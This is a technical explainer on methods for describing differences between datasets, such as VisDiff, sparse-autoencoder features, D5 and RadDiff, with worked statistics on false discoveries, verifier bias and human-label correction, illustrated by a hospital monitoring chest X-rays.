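At the hospital, the most distinctive images would almost all have dark borders, since these appear on 95% of June's images and 2% of the old ones, a ratio of 47.5. The ratio for pacemakers is 2.25. If borders and pacemakers occur independently, the ratio for an image with both is about 107 (47.5 × 2.25), so such images should rank highest and both properties might appear in the captions, provided the classifier learns the weaker difference as well as the obvious one. The hospital should also rank images that it kept out of the classifier's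 training, because a classifier can memorise individual X-rays. The hospital can't tell how common pacemakers are from ten top-ranked images that have them, so a verifier still has to score the description on all the data.

### Noisy-Diff

Flora and colleagues built Noisy-Diff, a benchmark in which most images in the two data sets being compared are alike. They use COCO, a collection of photographs labeled with everyday objects. For each comparison, they take all the photographs with one main object, such as a dog, and choose two other objects, such as a surfboard and a motorcycle. One data set contains photographs of dogs with surfboards, the other contains photographs of dogs with motorcycles, and both contain many other photographs of dogs. The system has to name both added objects.

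The added object appears in roughly 5% to 50% of the photographs, depending on how common it is in COCO. Bananas are near the bottom of this range and people are near the top, so not every comparison tests a rare change.

The score is the cosine similarity between the system's description and the object's label, measured with a separate text embedding. The table gives the average over 90 comparisons, 15 for each of six main objects.

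| Method (2026) | Cosine similarity to the true label |
|---|---|
| VisDiff | 0.298 |
| Density ratio | 0.468 |
| SAE features, best of five | 0.548 |
| Density ratio, best of five descriptions | 0.615 |
| Best of three SAE features and two density-ratio descriptions | 0.678 |

The density ratio alone may be a stronger method than the SAE. With five attempts at each answer, the density ratio scored 0.615 and the SAE scored 0.548. Flora and colleagues conclude that the SAE does better, but they compare its score with 0.468 for the density ratio, which probably represents a single description.

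The combination did better than either method alone. Choosing the mixture of three and two because it scored highest on these same comparisons slightly exaggerates its advantage, but every other mixture also beat both single methods. In several cases, the density ratio found an object for which the SAE had no suitable feature.

On equivalent hardware, the 90 comparisons took 5.4 hours with VisDiff and 0.96 hours with the SAE method, including the time to compute the embeddings. VisDiff has to caption new samples for each comparison, while LatentDiff can reuse its embeddings. A hospital that compares each month's images with the same reference data would need to embed only the new images.

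VisDiff's scores tended to fall as the added object became rarer, with a correlation of −0.23, while the SAE method's scores showed almost no relationship to rarity. With only 90 comparisons, −0.23 is barely distinguishable from chance. VisDiffBench, where nearly every image differs between the sets, provides better evidence that rarity is the problem. The SAE method beat VisDiff there by 0.82 to 0.70 on easy pairs, 0.66 to 0.65 on medium pairs and 0.55 to 0.52 on hard pairs, all much smaller gaps than the 0.25 on Noisy-Diff.

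Flora and colleagues also tested a much larger collection, ImageNet's training images. They divided the images into two halves of about 650,000 and removed a different category, such as buildings, from each. The missing category made up 1% to 5% of a half. Computing the embeddings took about ten hours on a single Nvidia H100, and the comparisons took a few minutes. The average similarity was 0.41.

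This score hardly changed as the number of images grew from 200,000 to a million. More images should make small differences in a feature's activity easier to detect, so the remaining errors probably come more from the features and their names than from the amount of data.

### Why "pasture" can score well for "horse"

In one comparison of dog photographs, horses were added to one set and computers to the other. LatentDiff returned "pasture" for the set with horses and scored a similarity of 0.58, above the SAE method's average. Flora and colleagues reasonably argue that pastures may distinguish the two sets, since horses, unlike computers, are often found in them, so they consider their scores conservative.

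But the score can't confirm this. Cosine similarity measures how closely two words are related in meaning, without using the photographs, so "pasture" would get the same 0.58 even if none of them showed one. A verifier would have to count the pastures on each side to settle the question.

The ImageNet results show the same problem. Flora and colleagues list "builder" for buildings, "apartment" for establishments and "armor" for protective covers as representative successes. These answers are related to the correct ones, but a builder is a person and armor is only one kind of protective cover. If the hospital's system returned "cardiologist" for a rise in pacemakers, an operator might guess the cause or conclude that the images came from a different department.

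The measure may also favour single-word answers, because they are easier to match with a one-word label than a phrase like "a dog riding a wave at the beach", even if the phrase is true. The SAE method returns single words and VisDiff returns phrases, so part of the gap between them may come from the scoring.

Flora and colleagues also checked for exact matches when they compared LatentDiff with GSCLIP, which they adapted to choose from a vocabulary of 20,000 words. On Noisy-Diff, GSCLIP's average similarity was 0.47, compared with 0.55 for LatentDiff's SAE method. The differences in accuracy are easier to interpret than the differences in similarity.

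| Test (2026) | GSCLIP, first answer / top five | LatentDiff, first answer / top five |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy-Diff, exact word | 2.8% / 12.2% | 7.8% / 23.9% |
| Noisy-Diff, synonyms allowed | 2.8% / 12.8% | 11.1% / 24.4% |
| MetaShift, 66 possible labels | 30% / 63% | 46% / 72% |

LatentDiff was better on every measure. But with an average similarity of about 0.55, the top five answers included the right word or a synonym in only a quarter of cases. Some of the other answers may have been valid differences, like the pastures, but nobody counted them.

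### The same approach for text

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares collections of text in a similar way. Llama 3.3 70B processes each text, and an SAE converts the model's internal activity into 65,536 features. Other language models had already written descriptions of 61,521 of these features by comparing passages that activate a feature with passages that don't.

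A feature counts as present in a text if it is active on at least one word or part of a word. Jiang and colleagues then rank the features by prevalence difference. The SAE serves as both proposer and verifier, because it supplies 61,521 candidate descriptions in advance and checks all of them in a single reading of each text. A language model then writes new descriptions for the 200 features with the largest differences and merges them into at most ten statements. Another language model checks each statement against the texts.

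The top five sparse autoencoder (SAE) features scored 0.75 on film descriptions sorted by genre and 0.80 on answers rewritten in different tones. The score measures similarity to the known difference between the two collections, where 1 is a match and 0.5 is a related answer. GPT-5, which read both collections directly and described the difference in one sentence, scored 0.90 and 0.78. So when the difference was large, SAE features were no more accurate overall than a good language model.

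The main advantage of the SAE approach is that it uses fewer tokens. Jiang and colleagues built two alternatives in which Gemini 2.5 Flash describes the differences between individual pairs of answers and then summarises or clusters these descriptions. The alternatives used about 2 to 8 times as many tokens. The saving was largest when comparing one chatbot's answers with those of nine others, because each text's features can be reused in every comparison. The SAE approach needed 3.5 million tokens for this task, and the alternatives needed 25 to 28 million. With only two sets of answers, the alternatives used about twice as many tokens as the SAE approach. The models involved have different prices, so the savings in money may differ.

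The SAE statements also covered more of what was distinctive about a chatbot's answers in comparisons between many chatbots, but coverage was about the same or slightly worse with only two sets of answers. A hospital comparing June's radiology reports with older ones has only two sets, unless it compares many months or departments.

Jiang and colleagues tested rare content by planting ten texts among 990 ordinary ones. In one version, the ten texts were in Croatian and full of emojis. In another they discussed the rules of baseball in slang, and in a third they gave conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone. The task was to discover the unusual combination, which they measured for every pair of features with the normalised pointwise mutual information,

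NPMI(i, j) = log[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))] / (−log P(i, j)).

P(i) is the share of texts with feature i, and P(i, j) is the share with both i and j. Suppose Croatian and emojis appear in the same ten texts out of 1,000 and nowhere else. Then P(i, j), P(i) and P(j) are all 0.01, the numerator and denominator both equal log 100, and the NPMI is 1, its highest value. It would also be 1 if the two features appeared in the same 300 texts and nowhere else, so rarity by itself doesn't lower the score. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the researchers keep only pairs whose descriptions differ in meaning.

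The method recovered all the planted combinations. The researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find correlations in the same 1,000 texts, and its results changed when they shuffled the order. They then planted the combinations in a collection of 10,000 texts and gave it to Gemini in ten batches. At a rate of 0.2%, Gemini found the conservative slant of the economics texts in one batch and the other combinations in none. At 1%, it found the baseball slang in all ten batches but the Croatian emojis in only one. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an inexpensive model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably miss fewer combinations.

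This experiment looks for combinations within one collection, so it isn't a direct test of describing a shift. It also produces many pairs of features that someone has to sort through. But the hospital could extend the method to shifts by computing the NPMI for each period and looking for pairs that have become more closely linked. Jiang and colleagues did this for five OpenAI models released over several years. They found that requests for role-play and the personification of objects increasingly occurred together, and confirmed the trend with 185 new prompts.

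Their ordinary comparison of two collections is less sensitive to changes that affect a small share of the data. It discards any feature whose frequency differs by less than 3 percentage points, so it would keep the rise in pacemakers but miss an implant that went from 0% to 2% of reports. The hospital could lower the threshold, but more features would then pass by chance.

### The limits of a fixed dictionary

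An SAE can only reveal a change if it has a feature for it. If no feature responds specifically to the new implant, the implant may slightly raise the activity of features for metal or wires, or have no effect on any feature, and the word "implant" will not appear in the list. Flora and colleagues' tests give an idea of how much missing features can lower performance. LatentDiff scored 0.573 with all the SAE's features and 0.565 with the more consistent half, but only 0.419 with the most consistent quarter.

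An SAE is most likely to lack features for rare concepts, because a feature that helps reconstruct only a few training images barely lowers the reconstruction error. Comparing features is therefore least reliable for changes that are rare in both the SAE's training data and the hospital's data. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that SAEs for language models also miss rare concepts, and proposes specialised SAEs that represent frequent and rare concepts more evenly.

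A feature also needs an accurate name. About 4,000 of the 65,536 features that Jiang and colleagues used have no description, possibly because the company that trained the SAE removed many related to harmful content. A change in one of these features would show up as a number without a description. Similarly, LatentDiff's list of common English words may lack the radiological term that best fits a feature in X-rays.

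Even when an SAE represents a concept, its features may divide the concept up awkwardly. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, describe three known problems, which would affect the hospital's comparison in different ways:

- Splitting spreads one concept over several features. A bird's striped belly may activate one feature for stripes and another for bellies. A rise in pacemakers could likewise appear as small changes in features for wires, metal and the upper chest.
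- Absorption leaves gaps in a general feature where a more specific one takes over. A feature for implants might not respond to pacemakers, so its activity would understate the change.
- Composition merges concepts that often occur together. A single feature might respond to both pacemakers and curved spines, and an operator couldn't tell which had become more common.

A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily solve these problems. Klotz and colleagues matched SAE features with concepts that people had labelled in photographs. They then made pairs of images that differ in one property, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one, to test whether the matched features responded to the change. Features from larger dictionaries matched the labels more closely but tended to respond less reliably to these changes. Dictionaries of moderate size gave the best compromise.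 In LatentDiff, dictionary size mattered little, with average scores between 0.51 and 0.55 for dictionaries from 2 to 64 times as long as the embedding.

The hospital would do better with an SAE trained on medical images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) shows that this is feasible. Its SAEs reproduced up to 94% of the variance in the embeddings of medical images, and ten features were enough to recover 88% of the embeddings' performance on later tasks. But both figures are averages, so they would barely change if an SAE missed a finding that appears on one image in a thousand.

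Training an SAE on the data being compared removes the need for a dictionary that someone else trained. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, do this to find the kinds of text on which one language model predicts words better than another. They trained an SAE with 3,000 features on about 80 million words and had a language model name the results. The hospital has only 1,500 X-rays from June, so a new SAE could still fail to learn a feature for the few that show the implant. An implant on 1% of those X-rays would appear only 15 times, and *BEHAVIORBOX* excludes any feature that is active on fewer than ten items.

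The hospital can at least check whether its dictionary fits the new data. If the SAE reconstructs June's embeddings less accurately than the old ones, some of the change probably lies outside the SAE's features. The images with the largest errors are then worth looking at, although a general loss of image quality could also raise the error.

The density-ratio method works without a dictionary, but its descriptions still depend on the captions. Even if the captions are too vague to help, the ranking narrows 1,500 images to ten, which a radiologist could look through in a few minutes.

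## How false descriptions arise

A search sensitive enough to find rare changes will also report some that didn't happen. Even if the June images came from the same machines and the same kinds of patient as the validation images, a proposer asked for 60 differences would write 60, and a verifier would rank them. The hospital would then receive a list with a plausible description at the top.

### Sixty tests at once

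When there is no real difference, a test at the 0.05 level gives a positive result 5% of the time. Sixty such tests therefore produce three false positives on average, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is about 95% (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). When candidates overlap in meaning, the average is still three, but the false positives tend to occur together, as several versions of the same false description. VisDiff tests its 30 candidates at this level, which would produce up to 1.5 false positives on average. D5's stricter threshold of 0.001 would produce an average of 0.06 in 60 tests.

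The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/60 = 0.00083. The chance of one or more false positives is then at most 5%, however the tests are related, but many real differences also miss the stricter threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those accepted. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i for which

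p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/m) q,

where q is the tolerated rate. It then accepts the first i candidates. In this example q is 0.05, and the 54 candidates below the sixth all have p-values above 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00083 | 0.00083 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.00167 | 0.00083 |
| 3 | 0.0020 | 0.00250 | 0.00083 |
| 4 | 0.0031 | 0.00333 | 0.00083 |
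| 5 | 0.0045 | 0.00417 | 0.00083 |
| 6 | 0.0049 | 0.00500 | 0.00083 |

Bonferroni accepts two candidates and Benjamini-Hochberg accepts six. The fifth gets in despite exceeding its own limit, because the sixth meets its limit.

Bonferroni requires the number of tests in advance and Benjamini-Hochberg requires all the p-values at once, but a hospital may run a new comparison every month with no fixed end. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, uses LORD, a method for tests that arrive one after another. Each test uses up some of the tolerated error, and each discovery restores some. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, 41% of the accepted findings were false when each hypothesis was tested at 0.05, compared with about 1% under LORD. Repeatedly testing the same stream also inflates false alarms. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, ran an ordinary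 test at the 0.05 level after every new observation and got false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

### Confirming on fresh images

Picking the best of many candidate descriptions exaggerates its score. Suppose 60 unrelated descriptions are each true of 10% of the images in both sets. With 1,500 images sampled from each set, each measured difference varies around zero with a standard error of √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9/1,500) = 0.011. The largest of the 60 differences will typically be about 2.3 standard errors above zero, so the top description will appear to be about 2.5 percentage points more common in one set than in the other, even though its expected difference on new images is zero.

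The remedy is to divide each data set in two before starting. The system selects, proposes, rewords and ranks using one half, and the other half is used only to test the resulting descriptions. D5 gives its system half of each collection and keeps the rest for evaluation. The correction for multiple testing then only has to cover tests on the second half. If the hospital tests five descriptions on that half, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01 instead of 0.00083. Halving the data lowers the z-score for the pacemakers from 5.6 to 3.9, which still passes easily.

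A p-value is biased if it is computed on the same images that suggested the description, and correcting this takes fresh data, not a stricter threshold. Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg both assume that each p-value is valid by itself, and Sargsyan notes that no amount of FDR correction can fix a biased one. The bias is slight when a proposer reads captions of 40 images out of 3,000, but it could be considerable when a long-context model reads all 3,000, because any of them may have influenced the wording.

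The two halves also have to be truly separate. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) describe how modifying a language model changes its answers, and they keep all answers to one prompt in the same half. The hospital should likewise keep all of a patient's X-rays in the same half. If an AI agent writes and runs the analysis code, it could open the confirmation images by accident, so Sargsyan built a sandbox in which those files don't exist until the search ends.

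### When the verifier's errors change

Fresh images offer no protection against a verifier that makes the same mistake on all of them. Let θ be the true share of images that fit a description. The verifier's sensitivity q₁ is the probability of a yes for an image that fits, and its specificity q₀ is the probability of a no for an image that doesn't. The share of yes answers is then

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

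The first term counts the verifier's correct "yes" answers, and the second counts its false ones. Suppose 10% of the images in both periods show a pacemaker, but the verifier mistakes other hardware for a pacemaker more often in the sharper images from the new machines.

| | Reference images | Deployment images |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
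| Correct yeses | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| False yeses | 4.5% | 13.5% |
| Observed prevalence | 13.5% | 22.5% |

The verifier finds a rise of nine percentage points although nothing has changed. With 1,500 images per side, z is 6.4, so the description passes the Bonferroni correction and would also pass a confirmation test on a second half of the data. Collecting more images makes the false result more significant.

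For a rare property, specificity affects the measured frequency much more than sensitivity does. Here, a fall of 0.10 in specificity adds nine percentage points because it affects the 90% of images without a pacemaker, while the same fall in sensitivity would remove only one point because it affects the other 10%.

The verifier can also change while the images stay the same, for instance when a provider updates the model behind its interface. Rescoring both data sets with one version avoids this. For continuous monitoring, Li proposes a fixed set of human-labelled items that the current model rescores regularly. Since the items and labels never change, a growing gap between the model's scores and the labels must come from the model. This method detected a switch between two versions of Gemini in all 60 test runs. But a fixed set of X-rays from the old machines can't reveal errors that occur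 only on images from the new ones.

### Correcting the count with human labels

If the hospital knows the verifier's error rates, it can solve the equation for the true prevalence:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for language models that grade answers. They show that it works even if the share of correct answers differs between the labelled sample and the new data, provided that the model's error rates don't. In the pacemaker example, the error rates do differ. Correcting each period with its own rates gives 10% for both, but applying the reference rates to June gives (0.225 − 0.05)/0.85 = 20.6%, which widens the false difference from 9 to 10.6 percentage points.

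Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. Two models answered biology questions, and a third, Mistral Large, graded them. The first model was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the second, but Mistral's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model gave an estimated difference near zero, with an interval too wide to be useful. The best method got the direction right but overstated the lead at 14.9 points, and its 95% interval excluded the true value. Mistral graded the first model's answers barely better than guessing, with q₀ + q₁ − 1 at only 0.09, where guessing would give 0.

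That best method belongs to a family called prediction-powered inference, which corrects the average directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. A radiologist labels a random sample of L images from one period. With Z for the radiologist's answer and g for the verifier's, both 1 or 0, the estimate is

θ̂ = λ × (average g on the unlabelled images) + (average of Z − λg on the L labelled images).

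*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that this estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the verifier is biased. For example, if the verifier marks 45 of 200 labelled June images as showing a pacemaker and the radiologist marks 20, the estimate with λ = 1 is 0.225 + (20 − 45)/200 = 0.10. For the reference images, the verifier marks 27 and the radiologist marks 20, so the estimate is 0.135 + (20 − 27)/200 = 0.10, and the false rise disappears.

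The labels have to come from both periods. *Measuring the evolution of camera distance across a century of film* (2026) applies this principle to its estimates of how often films from each year use close-ups and other shots. Its model's accuracy varies over time, so the paper corrects each year's estimate using labelled films from a 25-year window around that year.

According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the verifier reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between its answers and the human ones. In the example, R² is 0.56 for the reference images but 0.29 for June. With λ = 1, the June estimate would be less precise than one based on the radiologist's 200 labels alone (a standard error of 0.028 versus 0.021). A λ of about 0.3 gives the verifier less weight and lowers the standard error to 0.018.

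A better verifier helps more. If pacemakers truly rose from 4% to 9%, 200 human labels per period would give a z of about 2.0, and adding a verifier with sensitivity and specificity of 0.97 would raise it to about 3.1.

An analyst who checks the estimate while labels are still coming in needs more labels. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) estimates the share of misinformation in a set of headlines, with an interval that stays valid however often the analyst checks it. The method needed 616 human labels, along with three inexpensive language models, to narrow the interval to ten percentage points. A single estimate from about 380 human labels would be as precise, but the analyst would have to fix that number in advance.

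Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often uncorrected labels lead to wrong conclusions. They tested 2,361 hypotheses from social science, such as whether one party's manifestos take more right-wing positions than another's, first with human labels and then with labels from 18 language models. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and missed effects were more common than false ones. Error rates approached 70% for p-values near 0.05, which is partly unavoidable because a few changed labels can move such a value across the 0.05 threshold.

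For 94.4% of hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. The hospital should therefore choose its verifier and its question before seeing any results, because if it keeps trying different ones, it will nearly always find one that confirms its suspicion, even if the suspicion is wrong. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when human and machine labels were mixed without correction. Statistical corrections lowered the rate further but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A corrected estimate that shows no change is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed, especially with few labels.

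### D5's discoveries under human review

D5 produced 3,296 discoveries on its collection of real problems, too many for people to check, so Zhong and colleagues picked 21 by hand. They chose discoveries that were relevant and typical of likely uses, that crowdworkers could judge without expertise, and that seemed likely to reach significance with fewer than 200 texts. Three crowdworkers read texts the system had not seen and rated how certain they were that each one fitted the description. The review cost about $1,500.

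Thirteen of the 21 survived a Benjamini-Hochberg correction with a false discovery rate of 10%. Strictly, only 12 should have, because the thirteenth had a p-value of 0.070, above its limit of 13/21 × 0.10 = 0.062. Neither count gives the share of the 3,296 discoveries that is true, because the hand-picking favoured discoveries that would pass, and some of the eight that failed may be real differences that needed more texts to detect.

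All 13 differences were smaller in the human ratings than in the verifier's.

| Description | Verifier's difference | Human difference |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for fair treatment of immigrants (Obama's speeches against Trump's) | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Mentions lack of legroom (a low-cost airline against its parent) | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Discusses coronavirus (headlines from 2020 against 2019) | 0.27 | 0.21 |
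| Uses vivid imagery (one cluster of poems against the rest) | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The verifier's figure was between 1.3 and 5 times the human one, with a median of about 2.8. Selection explains some of this difference, because the verifier scored the same half of the data that the candidates came from. The human figures may also be too low. Crowdworkers could answer "neutral" or "confusing", and those answers pull both averages towards 0.5, which shrinks the gap between them.

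The two sets of differences had a rank correlation of 0.71. With only 13 pairs, the true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.3 and 0.9. The verifier's scores are a reasonable guide to which descriptions to check first, but an operator shouldn't quote them as the size of a change.

### True statements that mislead

A description can be statistically significant even when the difference it describes is too small to matter. With 100,000 images per side, a rise in prevalence from 10% to 10.5% gives a z of 3.7, enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 60 candidates. Dunlap and colleagues used VisDiff to compare two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and one resulting description was that version 2 produces more "vibrant and contrasting colors" than version 1. They confirmed this without CLIP by measuring colour saturation, which was 2% higher on one set of prompts and 5%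 higher on another. The description is true, but a reader would probably imagine a larger change. A list of descriptions should therefore give each prevalence difference with its confidence interval, and the operator should decide beforehand the smallest difference worth reading about.

Counting paraphrases as separate findings distorts the error rate. Suppose a list contains ten wordings of "has a dark border", all true, and one false statement about the lungs. Only one in 11 statements is false, but one of the two distinct findings is wrong. In an early experiment by Zhong and colleagues, about a third of the valid descriptions were variations on another. To remove paraphrases, Pope and colleagues group descriptions whose scores rise and fall together across the same items, then keep one from each group. On X-rays, this could also merge "has a dark border" with "has a printed label in the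 corner", which mean different things but occur on the same images.

Systems that reward descriptions for telling two data sets apart also encourage long descriptions. Pope and colleagues found that their descriptions often combined several differences, and that a description could pass validation even if part of it was false. For example, "dark border and an enlarged heart" might pass even if only the border differs between the data sets, if the verifier accepts images that match only half the description. Testing each part separately solves this.

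Some descriptions seem clear until someone applies them. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "mentions people", which may or may not be true of "I woke up this morning." At the hospital, "elderly patient" is similarly ambiguous, and a verifier may use a different age cutoff on sharper images. To check a description for ambiguity, two radiologists can use it to label 50 images independently. If they often disagree, it needs more precise wording.

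A description can also name one of the data sets. When D5 compared reviews of two airlines, it proposed "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly", which can hardly be true of a Delta review, no matter how unfriendly Delta's staff were. Likewise, "shows a pacemaker on an image from the new machine" would have a positive prevalence difference even if pacemakers had become rarer.

A verifier may accept an item because it has a property correlated with the one described. Zhong and colleagues warned their crowdworkers about this, using the example of a review that praises a flight but doesn't mention breakfast, and so doesn't fit "mentions that the breakfast is good". If a verifier accepts such reviews and they are more common in one collection, good breakfasts will seem more common there too.

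The second problem arises even with perfect labels. D5 found that women mention children or family more often than men when describing happy moments, but Zhong and colleagues point out that women might mention people of all kinds more often. If more of June's X-rays show pacemakers, the hospital may have a new group of patients, or its cardiologists may have started ordering more X-rays. Comparing the share of X-rays with pacemakers separately for the geriatric clinic's patients and everyone else would help to tell which explanation is right. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) enters all its machine-written hypotheses into one regression on held-out data, with a Bonferroni correction. A description that only accompanies a stronger one then tends to lose significance. However, the regression can't establish a cause, and two paraphrases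 of the same description may both lose significance.

### Language models as benchmark judges

Most accuracy figures for these systems depend on another language model to judge whether a description matches the known difference. The main evidence that this works for VisDiff is a correlation of 0.80 between GPT-4's scores and the average score from four annotators, which shows that they mostly agreed on which descriptions were better. The correlation would be just as high if GPT-4 consistently scored higher than the annotators, so it doesn't show that GPT-4's scores are at the right level.

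Generous scoring affects Acc@5 most, because this measure keeps the best of five scores. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad descriptions, it has a 23% chance of accepting at least one of five independent bad ones. GPT-4 both wrote and judged VisDiff's candidates, and a model may score its own phrasing too highly.

Comparisons between systems are more reliable than the scores themselves. On SynD5, the best system's accuracy fell from 27% to 23% when Zhong and colleagues changed the judge, and rose to 53% when they also accepted merely similar answers, but the same system came first each time.

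The researchers found a similar pattern when rating relevance. Their ratings of individual descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with GPT-4's, 0.30 with Claude's and 0.10 with crowdworkers'. Yet every group's ratings showed that giving the proposer a goal made its descriptions more relevant. A judge whose ratings of single descriptions are unreliable can still be accurate enough to compare two systems over hundreds of them.

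Even with a perfect judge, a benchmark score would not show how many of a system's descriptions are false, which is what the hospital most needs to know. The benchmark gives credit for finding the planted difference but doesn't penalize false descriptions listed with it. A system could therefore score an Acc@5 of 0.80 even if four of the five descriptions in every list were false.

### A null test

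The hospital can measure its rate of false descriptions by running the system on data with no shift. It divides the reference patients at random into two groups, treats one group's X-rays as deployment data, and repeats every step, from selecting images to the final significance test. Any description that passes that test is a false positive.

Twenty runs are much more informative than one. With a correctly applied Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5%, about one run in 20 should produce any description, and the chance that four or more of the 20 do is less than 2%. Four would therefore suggest a fault, such as images of the same patient in both groups or a proposer that was given the confirmation images. For text, Pope and colleagues report an average cost of about $0.09 per hypothesis. At that rate, 20 runs with 60 candidates each would cost about $110.

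The same runs can also provide a p-value for the real comparison. It is calculated as in a monitor's permutation test, with the top description's score as the statistic. Each random run also picks its best from 60 candidates, so the p-value accounts for the number of candidates. With 99 runs, it can't fall below 0.01. The random groups have to be as large as the real data sets, because smaller groups produce larger chance differences.

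Published tests come close to measuring how often a method reports a difference when none exists, but they don't quite do it. VisDiff's accuracy fell to nearly zero when both sets had the same mixture of images. This shows that its output didn't include the original difference, but it may still have described others. Pope and colleagues compared a language model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, where they expected little change, none of 135 hypotheses passed. However, the two models did differ, and about 10 of 50 hypotheses passed on another set of prompts.

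A null test on random halves can't detect a verifier whose errors depend on the machine, because both halves contain the same mix of machines. The hospital still needs human labels from June to detect those errors. Comparing two earlier months would be a harder test, since it includes the ordinary variation in patients and staff that random halves remove.

A system that never outputs anything would pass a null test, so the hospital should also plant a known difference. It could add X-rays with pacemakers to one half until they are five percentage points more common there than in the other half, then count how often the system finds the difference. Pope and colleagues ran this kind of check by instructing a model to adopt one of 36 personas. Their system identified the persona in every run, although only 65% of the individual hypotheses described it. These personas changed nearly every answer,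 whereas the planted pacemakers would change one image in twenty.

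## Adapting the method to radiology

VisDiff's models were trained mainly on photographs from the web, where differences between groups of images tend to be large and to have everyday names. Chest X-rays look much more alike. The difference between two sets may be a faint haze behind the heart, and its name, "retrocardiac opacification", rarely appears in web captions. If BLIP-2 captions all 40 images in a sample "an X-ray of a person's chest", the language model has no differences in the captions to work from. Even if the language model guesses the difference correctly, CLIP may not recognise which images show it.

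Shen and colleagues tested VisDiff on 57 pairs of chest X-ray sets with a known difference, and its Acc@1 was 1.8%. RadDiff, which they developed from VisDiff, reached 47.4%.

### How RadDiff works

RadDiff keeps VisDiff's proposer and verifier but replaces the general models with medical ones. CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, writes a short report on each image in a sample of 20 per set. CheXzero, which resembles CLIP but was trained on X-rays and radiologists' reports, scores the candidate differences on every image. RadDiff also uses prompts for radiological findings.

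The proposer, GPT-4.1-nano, receives the images as well as the captions. It lists 5 to 10 findings that seem more common in one set. CheXzero ranks them, and the highest-scoring 5 or 10 go into the next round's prompt for the proposer to refine. Accuracy stopped improving after two or three rounds, probably because later rounds mostly reused earlier candidates.

RadDiff also crops the images between rounds. For each leading candidate, the proposer gives the corners of a rectangle where the difference should be visible, as fractions of the image's width and height. RadDiff cuts out these regions and shows them to the proposer in the next round. When one set showed fluid around the right lung, successive crops moved towards the lower part of that lung, where such fluid collects.

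In another comparison, one set of images showed normal-sized hearts and the other showed enlarged hearts. After the first round, "normal pulmonary vasculature" (blood vessels in the lungs) scored 0.846, "normal osseous structures" (bones) scored 0.844, and a description of normal heart size scored 0.830. After refinement, normal heart size ranked first. The other two may well have been real differences between the sets, since patients with normal hearts tend to have fewer other problems.

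Refinement didn't always make descriptions more precise. When one set showed a dense patch in the upper right lung, the first round's best candidate described cloudy areas in both lungs. Shen and colleagues call the later descriptions more anatomically specific, but these still referred to both lungs and never mentioned the upper right lung.

### RadDiffBench

RadDiffBench is a benchmark based on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports from a hospital in Boston. GPT-4o read sample reports and proposed 150 pairs of conditions, such as "moderate right pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion". Radiologists kept 57 pairs for the benchmark and rated 23 of them easy, 21 medium and 13 hard.

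Shen and colleagues then found images by searching the reports for keywords. GPT-4o-mini assigned each retrieved report to one condition, the other, or neither. This produced an average of 614 images per pair. Radiologists checked the assignments and found them almost always correct.

Radiology reports often compare an X-ray with the patient's previous one, which causes a problem for the benchmark. One hard pair contrasts stable with worsening patches in the lungs, but a single X-ray can't show whether a patch has grown. A system that misses this difference may still have described the images correctly.

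### What each change contributed

The table shows the results as Shen and colleagues added one component at a time. Each partial match counts as half a point, so RadDiff's 47.4% is 27 points out of 57, not necessarily 27 correct descriptions.

| System (2026) | First description | Best of top five | Best of full list | First description, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDiff | 1.8% | 3.5% | 28.9% | 0% |
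| + CheXagent captions | 9.6% | 30.7% | 78.1% | 7.7% |
| + CheXzero as verifier | 28.9% | 57.9% | 78.1% | 7.7% |
| + Radiology prompts | 29.8% | 62.3% | 84.2% | 7.7% |
| + Images beside captions | 33.3% | 63.2% | 86.8% | 0% |
| + Repeated rounds, ten candidates fed back | 45.6% | 65.8% | 86.0% | 19.2% |
| + Cropping (full RadDiff) | 47.4% | 67.5% | 90.4% | 23.1% |
| Expert reports and repeated rounds, no cropping | 50.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% | 42.3% |

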